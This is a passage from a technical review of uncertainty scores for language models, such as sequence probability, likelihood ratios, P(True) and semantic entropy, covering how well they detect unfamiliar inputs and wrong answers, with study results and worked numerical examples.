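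Input perplexity also has a weakness that classifiers don't share. One test appended "and true is true" five times to sentences. The repetition is strange but easy to predict once the phrase has appeared. The AUROC was 20%, so the language model usually found the altered texts more probable than the normal ones. In another test, the sentences in each pair differed only in one word, which was replaced by its opposite, and the AUROC was 4.5%.

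Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, address this kind of problem by comparing two models. One is a general base model and the other is the same model after fine-tuning on the familiar texts:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

A high value means that fine-tuning made the text relatively less probable. The base model serves the same purpose as the background Gaussian in the relative Mahalanobis distance, but the ratio applies to the text itself rather than to averaged activations. Both models are decoder-only, like most current large language models. Each uses a single network to process the prompt and generate the reply.

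With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and short film reviews as the unfamiliar ones, plain likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the likelihood ratio had 100%. Most of this gap is due to length. The posts are much longer than the reviews, so they have a lower total probability, but this effect largely cancels in the ratio because both models score the same text. A length-normalised baseline would have been a harder test of the ratio.

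On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, the unfamiliar requests came from the same general setting as the familiar ones, and the ratio reached 92%, compared with 82% for likelihood. For spam in text messages, likelihood did better, with 96% compared with 87% for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues point out that such spam often contains deliberate misspellings, so a base model trained on ordinary language represents it poorly.

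They also applied the ratio to generated answers, because short questions contain little information. MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, received the question whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30 and gave 30 as its answer. The results for detecting such questions depended heavily on which part of the text the ratio covered:

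| Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Question only | Answer only | Answer given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 13% | 61% | 75% |
| Mathematics | Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Law | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 39% | 89% | 13% |
| Law | Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 92% | 99% | 0.5% |

The ratio for the answer given the question is the version most similar to sequence probability. It separated familiar from unfamiliar questions almost perfectly in one case, but ranked them almost entirely backwards in another. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 50% in every case. A developer without examples of unfamiliar questions could not have known which version to choose.

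### Why the classifier mechanism may not carry over

An image classifier's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs largely because its deep layers keep only the features that distinguish its classes. In text generation, confidence doesn't reliably fall on unfamiliar inputs, for several possible reasons. These explanations remain hypotheses because the experiments test them only indirectly.

Some phrases, such as "All images are copyrighted", may be probable whatever the input, since a model can write them without using anything in the article. A direct test would compare the probability of the same sentence after many different articles, but none of these papers reports one. Stock phrases can't be the only source of confidence that looks unearned, because copied text is also easy to predict. One summary that Ren and colleagues' combined score rated among the best for CNN and Daily Mail repeats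 a photo caption from the article word for word, and raters gave it 0.8 out of 1.

There is better evidence that each token depends heavily on the ones before it. In a classifier, only the input can raise confidence, but a language model also conditions on its own output. Suppose a 20-token stock phrase begins with a token of probability 0.05, and each later token has probability 0.99. Doubt about the input affects only the first token, and the perplexity is 1.17. A faithful summary with a probability of 0.7 for every token has a perplexity of 1.43, so it looks less familiar. The repeated "and true is true" shows this effect in real models, although there the repetition was in the input. But this dependence exists in every language model, including those whose perplexity detected unfamiliar text well, so it can't explain why results differ so much between experiments.

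A third idea is that a language model's features filter out little, because predicting all kinds of text requires features for all kinds of text. An unfamiliar article would then produce strong activations. The success of the distance scores supports the claim that the features filter out little. Ren and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to separate the decoder's averaged activations on BBC articles from those on general web text, and it distinguished BBC articles from every other set with an AUROC of at least 98%. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes earlier findings that pretrained models sort texts into clean clusters by domain, and that fine-tuning on a task breaks up these clusters.

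But rich features didn't stop the MSP from working in image classifiers. The pretrained network that Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned on flowers or pets had an average AUROC of 99%. The difference may be in the last layer. A photograph of a flower matches none of the classes in a pet classifier, so no logit stands out. A vocabulary of word pieces, however, contains a sensible next token for almost any text, and a model with features for that text can predict the token with confidence. If this explains the difference, detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs leave the model without a good option, and rich features harm it only when combined with a vocabulary that covers almost any text. Measuring the lengths of feature vectors and the gaps between logits on unfamiliar text, as Pearce and colleagues did for images, would test this.

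### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

The training set of a handwritten-digit classifier defines what counts as in-distribution, but a general language model's training set may include news, forums, legal documents and code in dozens of languages. According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), this breadth blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Hofmann and colleagues add that the data are often secret and that training happens in several phases. A request might resemble much of the web text used at the start of training but none of the examples of good replies used late in training.

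One response is to test inputs that are missing from the training data. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose developers hadn't specifically included German, to translate sentences into English, and tried to detect which sentences were German. The averaged MSP had an AUROC of 59%, likelihood had 54%, and the best score had only 71%. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the training data may well have included some German within web text in other languages. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding typos to the model's inputs. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, but they are very different from the unfamiliar inputs that worry developers.

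Some inputs are still unfamiliar to language models. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), their performance can degrade abruptly after a severe change, such as a switch to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Even very large models remain limited by their training data, according to another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

Some researchers define "out-of-distribution" by what the developer wants to exclude. *Trust The Typical* counts jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, as out-of-distribution by definition, on the grounds that they must deviate from natural language. That is doubtful for jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role, which can consist of ordinary sentences. They may differ from a chosen reference set of requests the developer considers safe, but that doesn't make them different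 from the training data.

Zhang and colleagues explicitly measure familiarity against the fine-tuning data. They argue that the meaning of "in-distribution" needs revisiting now that developers usually fine-tune a general model. By this measure, a question about nuclear power is unfamiliar to the mathematics model even though its base model was probably trained on a lot of text about the subject. They suggest using the ratio to decide which of the two models should answer, so a question flagged as unfamiliar would go to the general model instead of being refused.

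## Does sequence probability detect wrong outputs?

In classifiers, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was better at detecting wrong labels than at flagging unfamiliar inputs, and the same could be true of sequence probability. A summariser need not assign low probability to a good summary just because the article comes from an unfamiliar newspaper, so sequence probability might miss the change of newspaper but still detect bad summaries. In tests on language models, its ability to detect wrong outputs ranges from good to worse than chance, depending on the kind of text and on how researchers decide which outputs are wrong.

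### Short factual answers

Hobelsberger and colleagues compared sequence probability with three alternatives on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They computed sequence probability with LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty scores for language models. The tasks were yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

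One alternative was to ask the model for a confidence figure along with its answer. Another was to sample five answers and measure how similar they were. The third, CoCoA, multiplies an answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten sampled answers:

$$U(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \big(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\big).$$

Here $s$ is the probability, according to a separate model, that one answer implies the other. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

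| Task | Sequence probability | Stated confidence | Agreement of five answers | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 67% | 65% | not reported | 69% |
| Questions about a passage | 84% | 57% | 76% | 84% |
| Trivia | 84% | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| School maths | 84% | 55% | not reported | 79% |

Sequence probability detected wrong answers as well as CoCoA on trivia and better on maths, using one generated answer instead of eleven. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong because it hardly varied. It averaged 98.8% on the maths problems, while the model got 65% of them right.

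The comparison is weakened because the two scores ranked different sets of answers. Asking for a confidence figure changes the prompt, and the model answered 50% of the trivia questions correctly in that run, compared with 61% in the run for sequence probability. The passage result for sequence probability is also weak because it depends on only about 34 wrong answers, or 11% of 310.

The most surprising result is the AUROC of only 67% on yes-or-no questions. One-word answers don't vary in length or phrasing, which distort sequence probability elsewhere, so some of the weakness must come from the token probabilities themselves.

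*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on a wider set of models. The table compares sequence probability with Deg, a score based on how much several sampled answers agree. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Trivia: probability | Trivia: agreement | Maths: probability | Maths: agreement | Code: probability | Code: agreement |
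|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 68% | 70% | 47% | 46% | 56% | 55% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 85% | 76% | 61% | 52% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 81% | 62% | 62% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% | 84% | 58% | 67% | 43% | 61% |

On trivia, sequence probability beat agreement by 9 points on the larger Qwen model but did worse on the other three models, including by 24 points on the larger Llama model. Averaged over seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage, agreement was the best method overall, and sequence probability was the best of those that need only one output.

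For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, sequence probability had an AUROC of 84% in one study and 60% in the other. Noisy grading alone can't explain a 24-point gap, because Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that using a single language model as the judge gives a margin of about 8 points either way. Wrong answers were still detectable in the study with the 60% result, where agreement reached 84%. The gap may exist because the prompts led to answers in different forms. If the model sometimes states the fact in a full sentence, the answer's sequence probability falls, but the meaning of the samples barely changes. This is a guess, and settling it would take a test with the same prompts.

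Neither study measured sequence probability on a very large model. Ou and colleagues included DeepSeek-V3, but only with methods that don't need token probabilities.

### Code and worked solutions

Sequence probability was close to chance on code, with an AUROC between 43% and 59%. The reported margins are about 5 points either way, so few of these figures differ clearly from 50%. A programmer can name variables and order statements in many ways, and each choice lowers the probability of the program without making it less correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that sequence probability was among the better scores for longer code, but they ranked the scores against each other, so it could still be a weak detector if the others were weak too.

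The maths results without reasoning are hard to interpret because the models solved so few problems. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model seems to have solved fewer than 10% of them. When Hobelsberger and colleagues let it write intermediate steps, it solved 69%.

Ou and colleagues also repeated their tests with a prompt that asked for a chain of reasoning before the answer. For the two Qwen models, the prompt affected the two scores differently.

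| Model and task | Probability, answer only | Probability, with reasoning | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, trivia | 68% | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| 1.7 billion, maths | 47% | 71% | 46% | 88% |
| 4 billion, trivia | 85% | 65% | 76% | 88% |
| 4 billion, maths | 61% | 66% | 52% | 87% |

With reasoning, agreement scored at least 15 points higher than sequence probability in every row. For the larger model on trivia, sequence probability was the better score without reasoning but became much worse when reasoning was added. The answers also changed between the two settings, so part of the drop may have come from the different answers rather than the score.

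In a response with a long chain of reasoning, the probability of the reasoning can easily outweigh that of the final answer. Suppose two responses each contain 200 tokens of reasoning. The first has a geometric mean token probability of 0.92 in its reasoning and ends with an answer of probability 0.5. The second has a mean of 0.90 and ends with an answer of probability 0.9. The second response's answer adds 0.59 to its log-probability relative to the first, but the first response's reasoning adds 4.4 relative to the second, so the first response has the higher sequence probability despite its less probable answer.

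It also stops making sense as a probability of being right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the $N$ outputs into bins $B_m$ by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

For the larger Qwen model on maths with reasoning, sequence probability had an ECE of 82%, about the same as the share of problems the model solved, as would be expected if nearly every response had a confidence close to zero. Length normalisation reduced the ECE to 6%, but the AUROC also fell, from 66% to 60%.

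### Giving more weight to the tokens that matter

Most tokens in a long answer have little to do with whether it is right. Several methods therefore give each token a weight $w_t$ according to its relevance:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,w_t} = \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log p_t\Big).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. Sequence probability sets every weight to 1, and its length-normalised form sets every weight to $1/T$. MARS, one of the methods in the 2026 comparison, gives larger weights to tokens that contribute more to the meaning of the answer.

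In principle, this weighting fixes the ranking of the answer with 99 correct tokens at a probability of 0.99 and a wrong date at 0.05. Its geometric mean was 0.961, higher than the 0.95 of an answer without errors. If the date gets half of the total weight, the score falls to $0.05^{0.5} \times 0.99^{0.5} = 0.22$, and the answer with the wrong date ranks below the one without errors.

In practice, MARS has improved little on perplexity. On trivia without reasoning, its AUROC differed from that of perplexity by between −2.2 and +0.7 points across the four models that Ou and colleagues tested. Short answers leave little to reweight, but MARS did little better on longer outputs, where weighting should help most. With reasoning, the differences for the two Qwen models ranged from −0.8 to +2.1 points on trivia and maths. On code without reasoning, they ranged from −8 to +9 points, too erratic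 to count as an improvement given that each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Ielanskyi and colleagues, however, found that weighting token probabilities by importance was counterproductive in most of their settings. On question answering, TokenSAR, one such method, ranked among the top three scores in 6.2% of cases, half as often as plain perplexity. A related method, SentenceSAR, did so in 43.8% of cases, but it uses the similarity between whole sampled answers, so its success is stronger evidence for measuring agreement between answers than for weighting tokens.

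Methods that select the relevant tokens in a chain of reasoning have done even worse. CoT-UQ weights the reasoning by its relevance to the final answer. Its variants that use token probabilities had AUROCs of 48% to 57% on trivia and maths with the Qwen models, compared with 65% to 71% for sequence probability. Perhaps uncertainty about the answer is spread along the chain, and a method that keeps only a few tokens misses most of it.

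Changing the token weights also cannot reveal an error to which the model assigns high probability. If the model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.95, the score stays high even with extra weight on the date.

### Counting disagreements in a reasoning trace

A *trace* is the full text a model writes on the way to an answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. A method called UQAC scores a trace by following attention weights back from the final answer to find the tokens it depended on, then multiplying their probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the selected tokens but replaced every probability with the same constant for all traces. Calibration generally improved, even though the new score depends only on the number of selected tokens. With a constant of 0.95, for example, a trace with 20 selected tokens scores 0.36 and one with 40 scores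 0.13. Much of UQAC's benefit for calibration may therefore have come from the number of tokens it selected.

This suggested counting something more informative, namely the places where two models disagree about what comes next. The method has three steps:

1. The main model writes a trace.
2. A smaller model from the same family reads the trace, and at every position the software compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
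3. The software counts the positions where the difference exceeds a threshold, which the paper calls *divergent tokens*.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}.$$

Measured in bits, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, if only two tokens are possible and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. With 0.7 and 0.3 against 0.3 and 0.7, it is 0.12. The threshold for the Qwen2.5 models was 0.5, so only the position in the first example would count.

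A trace with no divergent tokens gets a confidence of 0.95, and each divergent token lowers it by 0.09, to a minimum of 0.05 at ten or more. A second version raises the mean token probability of the trace to the power $m + 4$, where $m$ is the number of divergent tokens. With a mean of 0.95, this gives a confidence of 0.81 for no divergent tokens and 0.70 for three.

The main experiment used eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of maths problems. The usual scores, which average token probabilities or entropies over the whole trace, had AUROCs of 72.7% to 73.8%. Counting alone reached 75.3%, and adding the mean token probability raised this to 80.8%. Despite the paper's title, most of the gain came from combining the two. UQAC and its variant did worse than the usual scores, reaching at most 66.7%, which is consistent with the poor results of CoT-UQ.

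The paper emphasises calibration, where the improvement looks larger. Average ECE fell from between 32.7% and 42.4% for the usual scores to 13.0% for the count. But these figures can't be for the models at their usual accuracy. The largest Gemma model solved 89% of the problems in one benchmark, and its mean token probability, which the paper describes as overconfident, had an ECE of 44.5%. A score that is only overconfident can't be off by more than 11 points when accuracy is 89%. Li and colleagues computed ECE on repeated subsamples, which would explain the figures if the subsamples contained about as many wrong answers as right ones. In that case, the low ECE may not carry over to a model that is usually right or usually wrong. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers.

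Trace length may also contribute to the result. A longer trace has more positions where two models can disagree, and models tend to write more when a problem is hard. The main comparison doesn't include trace length as a separate score, so it's unclear how much information the disagreements add beyond what length alone provides.

The count can be computed without the main model's probabilities if two other models read the trace instead. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on competition maths, the readers were two small Qwen models, and the count measured disagreement between them. On traces where DeepSeek also stated its confidence, the stated figure was better at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 78% to 87% on the four benchmarks, compared with 60% to 74% for the count. Combining them hardly changed the ranking but reduced the stated figure's overconfidence, lowering the ECE from about 40% to between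 4% and 11%.

Asking for that figure lowered DeepSeek's average accuracy from 57.5% to between 45% and 52%, depending on the form of the request, whereas a count computed afterwards leaves the trace unchanged. According to Li and colleagues, *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu et al., 2026) showed that a model's confidence can also improve its reasoning.

### When the grading favours the score

A maths answer is easy to check against a reference, but many factual answers are not. Researchers usually grade them automatically, by word overlap or with a language model as the judge. If grading errors depend on answer length, sequence probability can look better at detecting wrong outputs than it is.

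Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris." Only one of its nine words appears in the reference, so its F1 score, a common measure of overlap, is 0.2. A grader with a threshold of 0.5 marks this correct answer wrong. The answer also has a lower sequence probability than a bare "Paris" would, so sequence probability appears to have detected an error. A made-up set of four answers shows how large this effect can be.

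| Answer | Sequence probability | Really right? | Right according to the grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Short | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| Long | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Long | 0.2 | no | no |

The AUROC is 50% with the true labels, no better than chance, but 100% with the grader's labels, because the grader and the score both separate short answers from long ones.

Random grading mistakes are less harmful. If every label has the same chance $p$ of being flipped, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the expected result is

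$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \mathrm{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p.$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, an AUROC of 85% falls to 78% and one of 75% falls to 70%. The differences between scores shrink, but their order stays the same. Labeling errors that depend on the answer affect some scores more than others and can change the order.

Santilli and colleagues (2025) compared word overlap, language-model judges and human annotators as ways to decide whether an answer is right. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, Santilli's group recommended language-model judges and identified answer length as an important reason why results vary. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that word overlap and language-model judges often disagreed about which answers were right, and therefore about which uncertainty scores were best. Most reference answers in their datasets were one or two words long, so any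 extra words in an answer greatly reduce its word-overlap score.

Choosing the grading method most favourable to a score can raise its rank a lot, and not only for sequence probability. The share of top-three places rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, from 12.5% to 50.0% for the lowest token probability, and from 31.2% to 56.2% for answer length. These are the largest gains possible from choosing a grading method, and they don't show that anyone has done so deliberately. But a researcher who picks one method for convenience could get a similar boost by accident.

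One remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for several judge models and prompts and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC could reach 4 points, as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten added little benefit. Averaging reduces the effect of random mistakes and of biases that differ between judges, but not of a bias they all share, such as a tendency to mark long answers as wrong.

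A stronger remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests, and writing tasks with rules that software can verify. When they added these tasks and used several judges for question answering, no score was best everywhere. Length normalisation made results worse in nearly every setting, except for detecting prompts whose words had been shuffled. Perplexity was above average for models trained to follow instructions but was not the best for any task. Plain sequence probability performed better, especially on longer code.

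Length can still matter when grading is exact, because longer answers may really be wrong more often. But a user could then get part of the same warning by counting words. Studies can separate the effect of length from that of sequence probability by reporting length as a baseline, as Ielanskyi and colleagues did, or by comparing answers of similar length.

### Confident falsehoods

Better grading and better weights can't help when a model has learned something false. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer a probability of 0.97. It gives "Paris" the same probability as the capital of France, and in both cases the remaining 0.03 is spread over other cities in the same way. Any score that depends only on how the probability is spread, including sequence probability, perplexity, the lowest token probability and entropy, must give both answers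 the same value.

Sampling more answers doesn't reveal the mistake either. Ten samples would nearly all be "Sydney", and Hobelsberger and colleagues point out that a model can get a good consistency score by repeating the same wrong answer. CoCoA has the same weakness because it multiplies its two parts. If all ten samples agree, the dissimilarity is zero and so is the uncertainty, whatever the probability of the answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues mention a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties and rejects more answers, but it would still accept "Sydney" because both are low. Comparing the answer with a second model's might reveal the mistake, but not if the second model learned the same falsehood from similar text.

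The same study applied a strict filter that accepted only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. The counts below, calculated from the accuracies it reports before and after filtering, show how often wrong answers passed.

| Task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 149 of 395 | 15 of 105 |
| Questions about a passage | 215 of 276 | 9 of 34 |
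| Trivia | 230 of 304 | 34 of 196 |
| School maths | 173 of 340 | 21 of 160 |

On trivia, the filter raised accuracy from 61% to 87% while keeping just over half of the answers. But across the four tasks, it accepted 79 of 495 wrong answers (16%) and rejected 42% of the right ones. Some of the 79 may be grading mistakes, and a stricter threshold might catch others. The model gave the rest a high probability and repeated them when prompted again.

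Research on these scores partly excludes such cases by definition. Ielanskyi and colleagues target *confabulations*, the subset of false outputs that arise from a model's uncertainty, which leaves out falsehoods the model has learned well. Aichberger and colleagues make a similar exclusion in their derivation by dropping the term for uncertainty about whether the model's weights are right.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't separate every wrong answer from the right ones. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 0.97 each, about 30 of them are wrong, and those have the same score as the correct ones. To find them, a user needs other information, such as a reliable document to check the answers against.

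## Does confidence become reliable again when generation is reduced to a choice among answers?

A sequence's probability depends on its length and wording as well as the model's uncertainty about the facts, because every possible string is a separate class. Developers can reduce the classes to a short list by giving the model lettered options, asking it whether a proposed answer is true, or grouping its sampled answers by meaning. None of these methods can expose a falsehood the model has learned well, but they might remove the errors caused by length and wording.

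### Lettered options

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, came closest to repeating the 2016 error-detection experiment on language models. They tested 14 chat models, which are fine-tuned to answer users, on five multiple-choice question sets. The models picked the most probable token at each step, and software then found the token that named the chosen letter. The score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at that token alone, so the length and phrasing of the response could have little effect on it. Two versions of the instructions produced very similar results, across about 600,000 prompts in total.

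The table shows eight of the models. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities but no logits, so the GPT models have no MaxLogit result.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC for errors, MSP | AUROC for errors, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 69% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 71% | 69% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 76% | – |
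| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% | – |

The MSP clearly beat chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and phrasing for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four. It also beat MaxLogit on 10 of the 12 models for which the two could be compared, as it had when detecting image classifiers' errors.

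Most of the models were overconfident, so their probabilities couldn't be read as chances of being right. Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that error detection should keep improving as models become more capable, but that calibration probably won't. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and calibration.

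Part of the rise in AUROC may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. Even a score that perfectly separates knowledge from guessing can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2a}.$$

With 40% accuracy, $k$ is 0.2 and the limit is 75%, while 85% accuracy raises $k$ to 0.8 and the limit to 97%. A more accurate model can therefore get a higher AUROC even if its confidence tracks its knowledge no better. But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, since SOLAR and Mixtral answered more questions correctly than Llama 3 8B and had much lower AUROCs.

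The same arithmetic applies to the weakest result, an average AUROC of 58% on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Plaut and colleagues suspect that its deliberately tricky questions mislead the models. They argue that WinoGrande isn't harder in general, because the average accuracy of 59% is similar to that on the other sets. But its questions have only two options, so guessing alone gives 50%. In the know-or-guess model, a language model with 59% accuracy on two options knows about 19% of the answers, and its AUROC can be at most 66%. With 54% accuracy on the four-option exam questions in MMLU, it knows 39% of the answers, and its AUROC can reach 86%.

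To show that the score is useful, the researchers let the models abstain when it fell below a threshold. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2. With calibrated probabilities, Chow's rule would put the threshold at two thirds. Because the models were overconfident, the researchers instead chose each threshold using 20 questions with known answers. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's result from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.3 points, because most of its answers were right and abstaining also gives up right answers.

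### Asking the model whether its answer is true

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found much better calibration in Anthropic's pretrained models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. These models had to see all the options, each with its own letter. Otherwise the probability would be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Users rarely supply a list of options, so the model usually has to produce the candidate answers itself.

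They then used the same format on the models' own answers:

1. The model samples an answer to a question.
2. A new prompt shows the question with this answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of the token for "true" is the confidence score, which the paper calls P(True).

Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models of every size were also better at judging answers from smaller models. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to recognise because it has already assigned them enough probability to generate them.

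In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared several such methods with sequence probability. They sampled four answers to each question, removed duplicates and had the model choose among the rest by letter. This creates three problems. The model may favour a letter because of its position, so the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results. Two sampled answers may both be right and split the probability, as similar dog breeds do in an image classifier. Finally, all the sampled answers may be wrong, but the model still has to choose one, so the researchers added "None of the above" and treated a high probability for it as a warning.

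The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's interface didn't return the probabilities needed for the missing entries.

| Score | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 40% | 41% |
| Same, length-normalised | 50% | 42% |
| Choice among sampled answers | 53% | 48% |
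| Low probability of "None of the above" | 73% | – |
| True or false | 74% | 48% |
| True or false, other samples shown | 69% | 51% |
| Choice first, then true or false | 74% | 52% |
| Same, minus probability of "None of the above" | 75% | – |

For PaLM-2, asking the model whether the answer was true turned a score that was worse than chance into a fairly good one. For GPT-3, the best result was barely above chance, so the method still couldn't identify that model's wrong answers. The comparison is also imperfect because each score was used to select its own answer from the samples, so the scores ranked different sets of answers. For PaLM-2, the accuracy of these sets ranged from 48% to 59%.

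Kadavath and colleagues had found that when "none of the above" replaced one of the ordinary options, their models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell. The two results are compatible because a probability that is always too low can still be higher when every other option is wrong, which is enough for ranking.

In the more recent tests, stated confidence ranked answers poorly for a small Llama model and well for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The tasks also differed, so model size may not be the reason.

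### Grouping answers by meaning

A third approach lets the model answer freely and then merges the answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced *semantic entropy* for this purpose in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers.

The software samples several answers and uses a separate language model to check which ones imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions form a group. If $C$ is a group of answers to the question $x$, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the distinct strings in it:

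$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} \tilde p(C \mid x) \log \tilde p(C \mid x).$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the group probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the groups found in the sample add up to one. A simpler version instead uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs no token probabilities.

Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.24 to each of four phrasings of the right answer and 0.04 to a wrong answer. A second model assigns 0.50 to each of two rival answers, each with one phrasing. If every phrasing counts separately, the first model has an entropy of 1.50 and the second 0.69, so the first looks less certain. Grouping the phrasings of the same answer gives the first model probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, which lowers its entropy to 0.17. The second model's entropy stays at 0.69, so the first model now correctly looks more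 certain.

A small grouping error can reverse this order again. If the software fails to recognise one of the four phrasings as equivalent, the groups have probabilities of 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.71. Wrongly merging two rival answers would lower the second model's entropy to zero. Some pairs have no clearly correct grouping. "In 1912" implies "in the early twentieth century" but not the reverse, so a test that requires each answer to imply the other separates them even though they don't conflict. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues say future methods should directly model these relations between general and specific answers.

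The number of samples also matters. With a single sample there is only one group, so semantic entropy is zero for every question and can't rank them. With ten samples it can't exceed 2.30, even if the model would give hundreds of different answers. Using ten samples also requires generating ten answers for each question and comparing up to 45 pairs.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. In later comparisons by Ielanskyi and colleagues and by Aichberger and colleagues, sometimes grouping did better and sometimes the probability of a single answer did. Grouping solves, in principle, the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, but a user with short factual questions may gain little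 for ten times the computation.

### When are probabilities over meanings calibrated?

A language model is trained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious that the total probability of all the ways to say "Paris" should match how often "Paris" is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of when it does. The paper measures *semantic confidence*, the probability of the most common meaning, which is the counterpart of the MSP with meanings as the classes. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when the most common meaning has a probability of 70%, it should be right 70% of the time.

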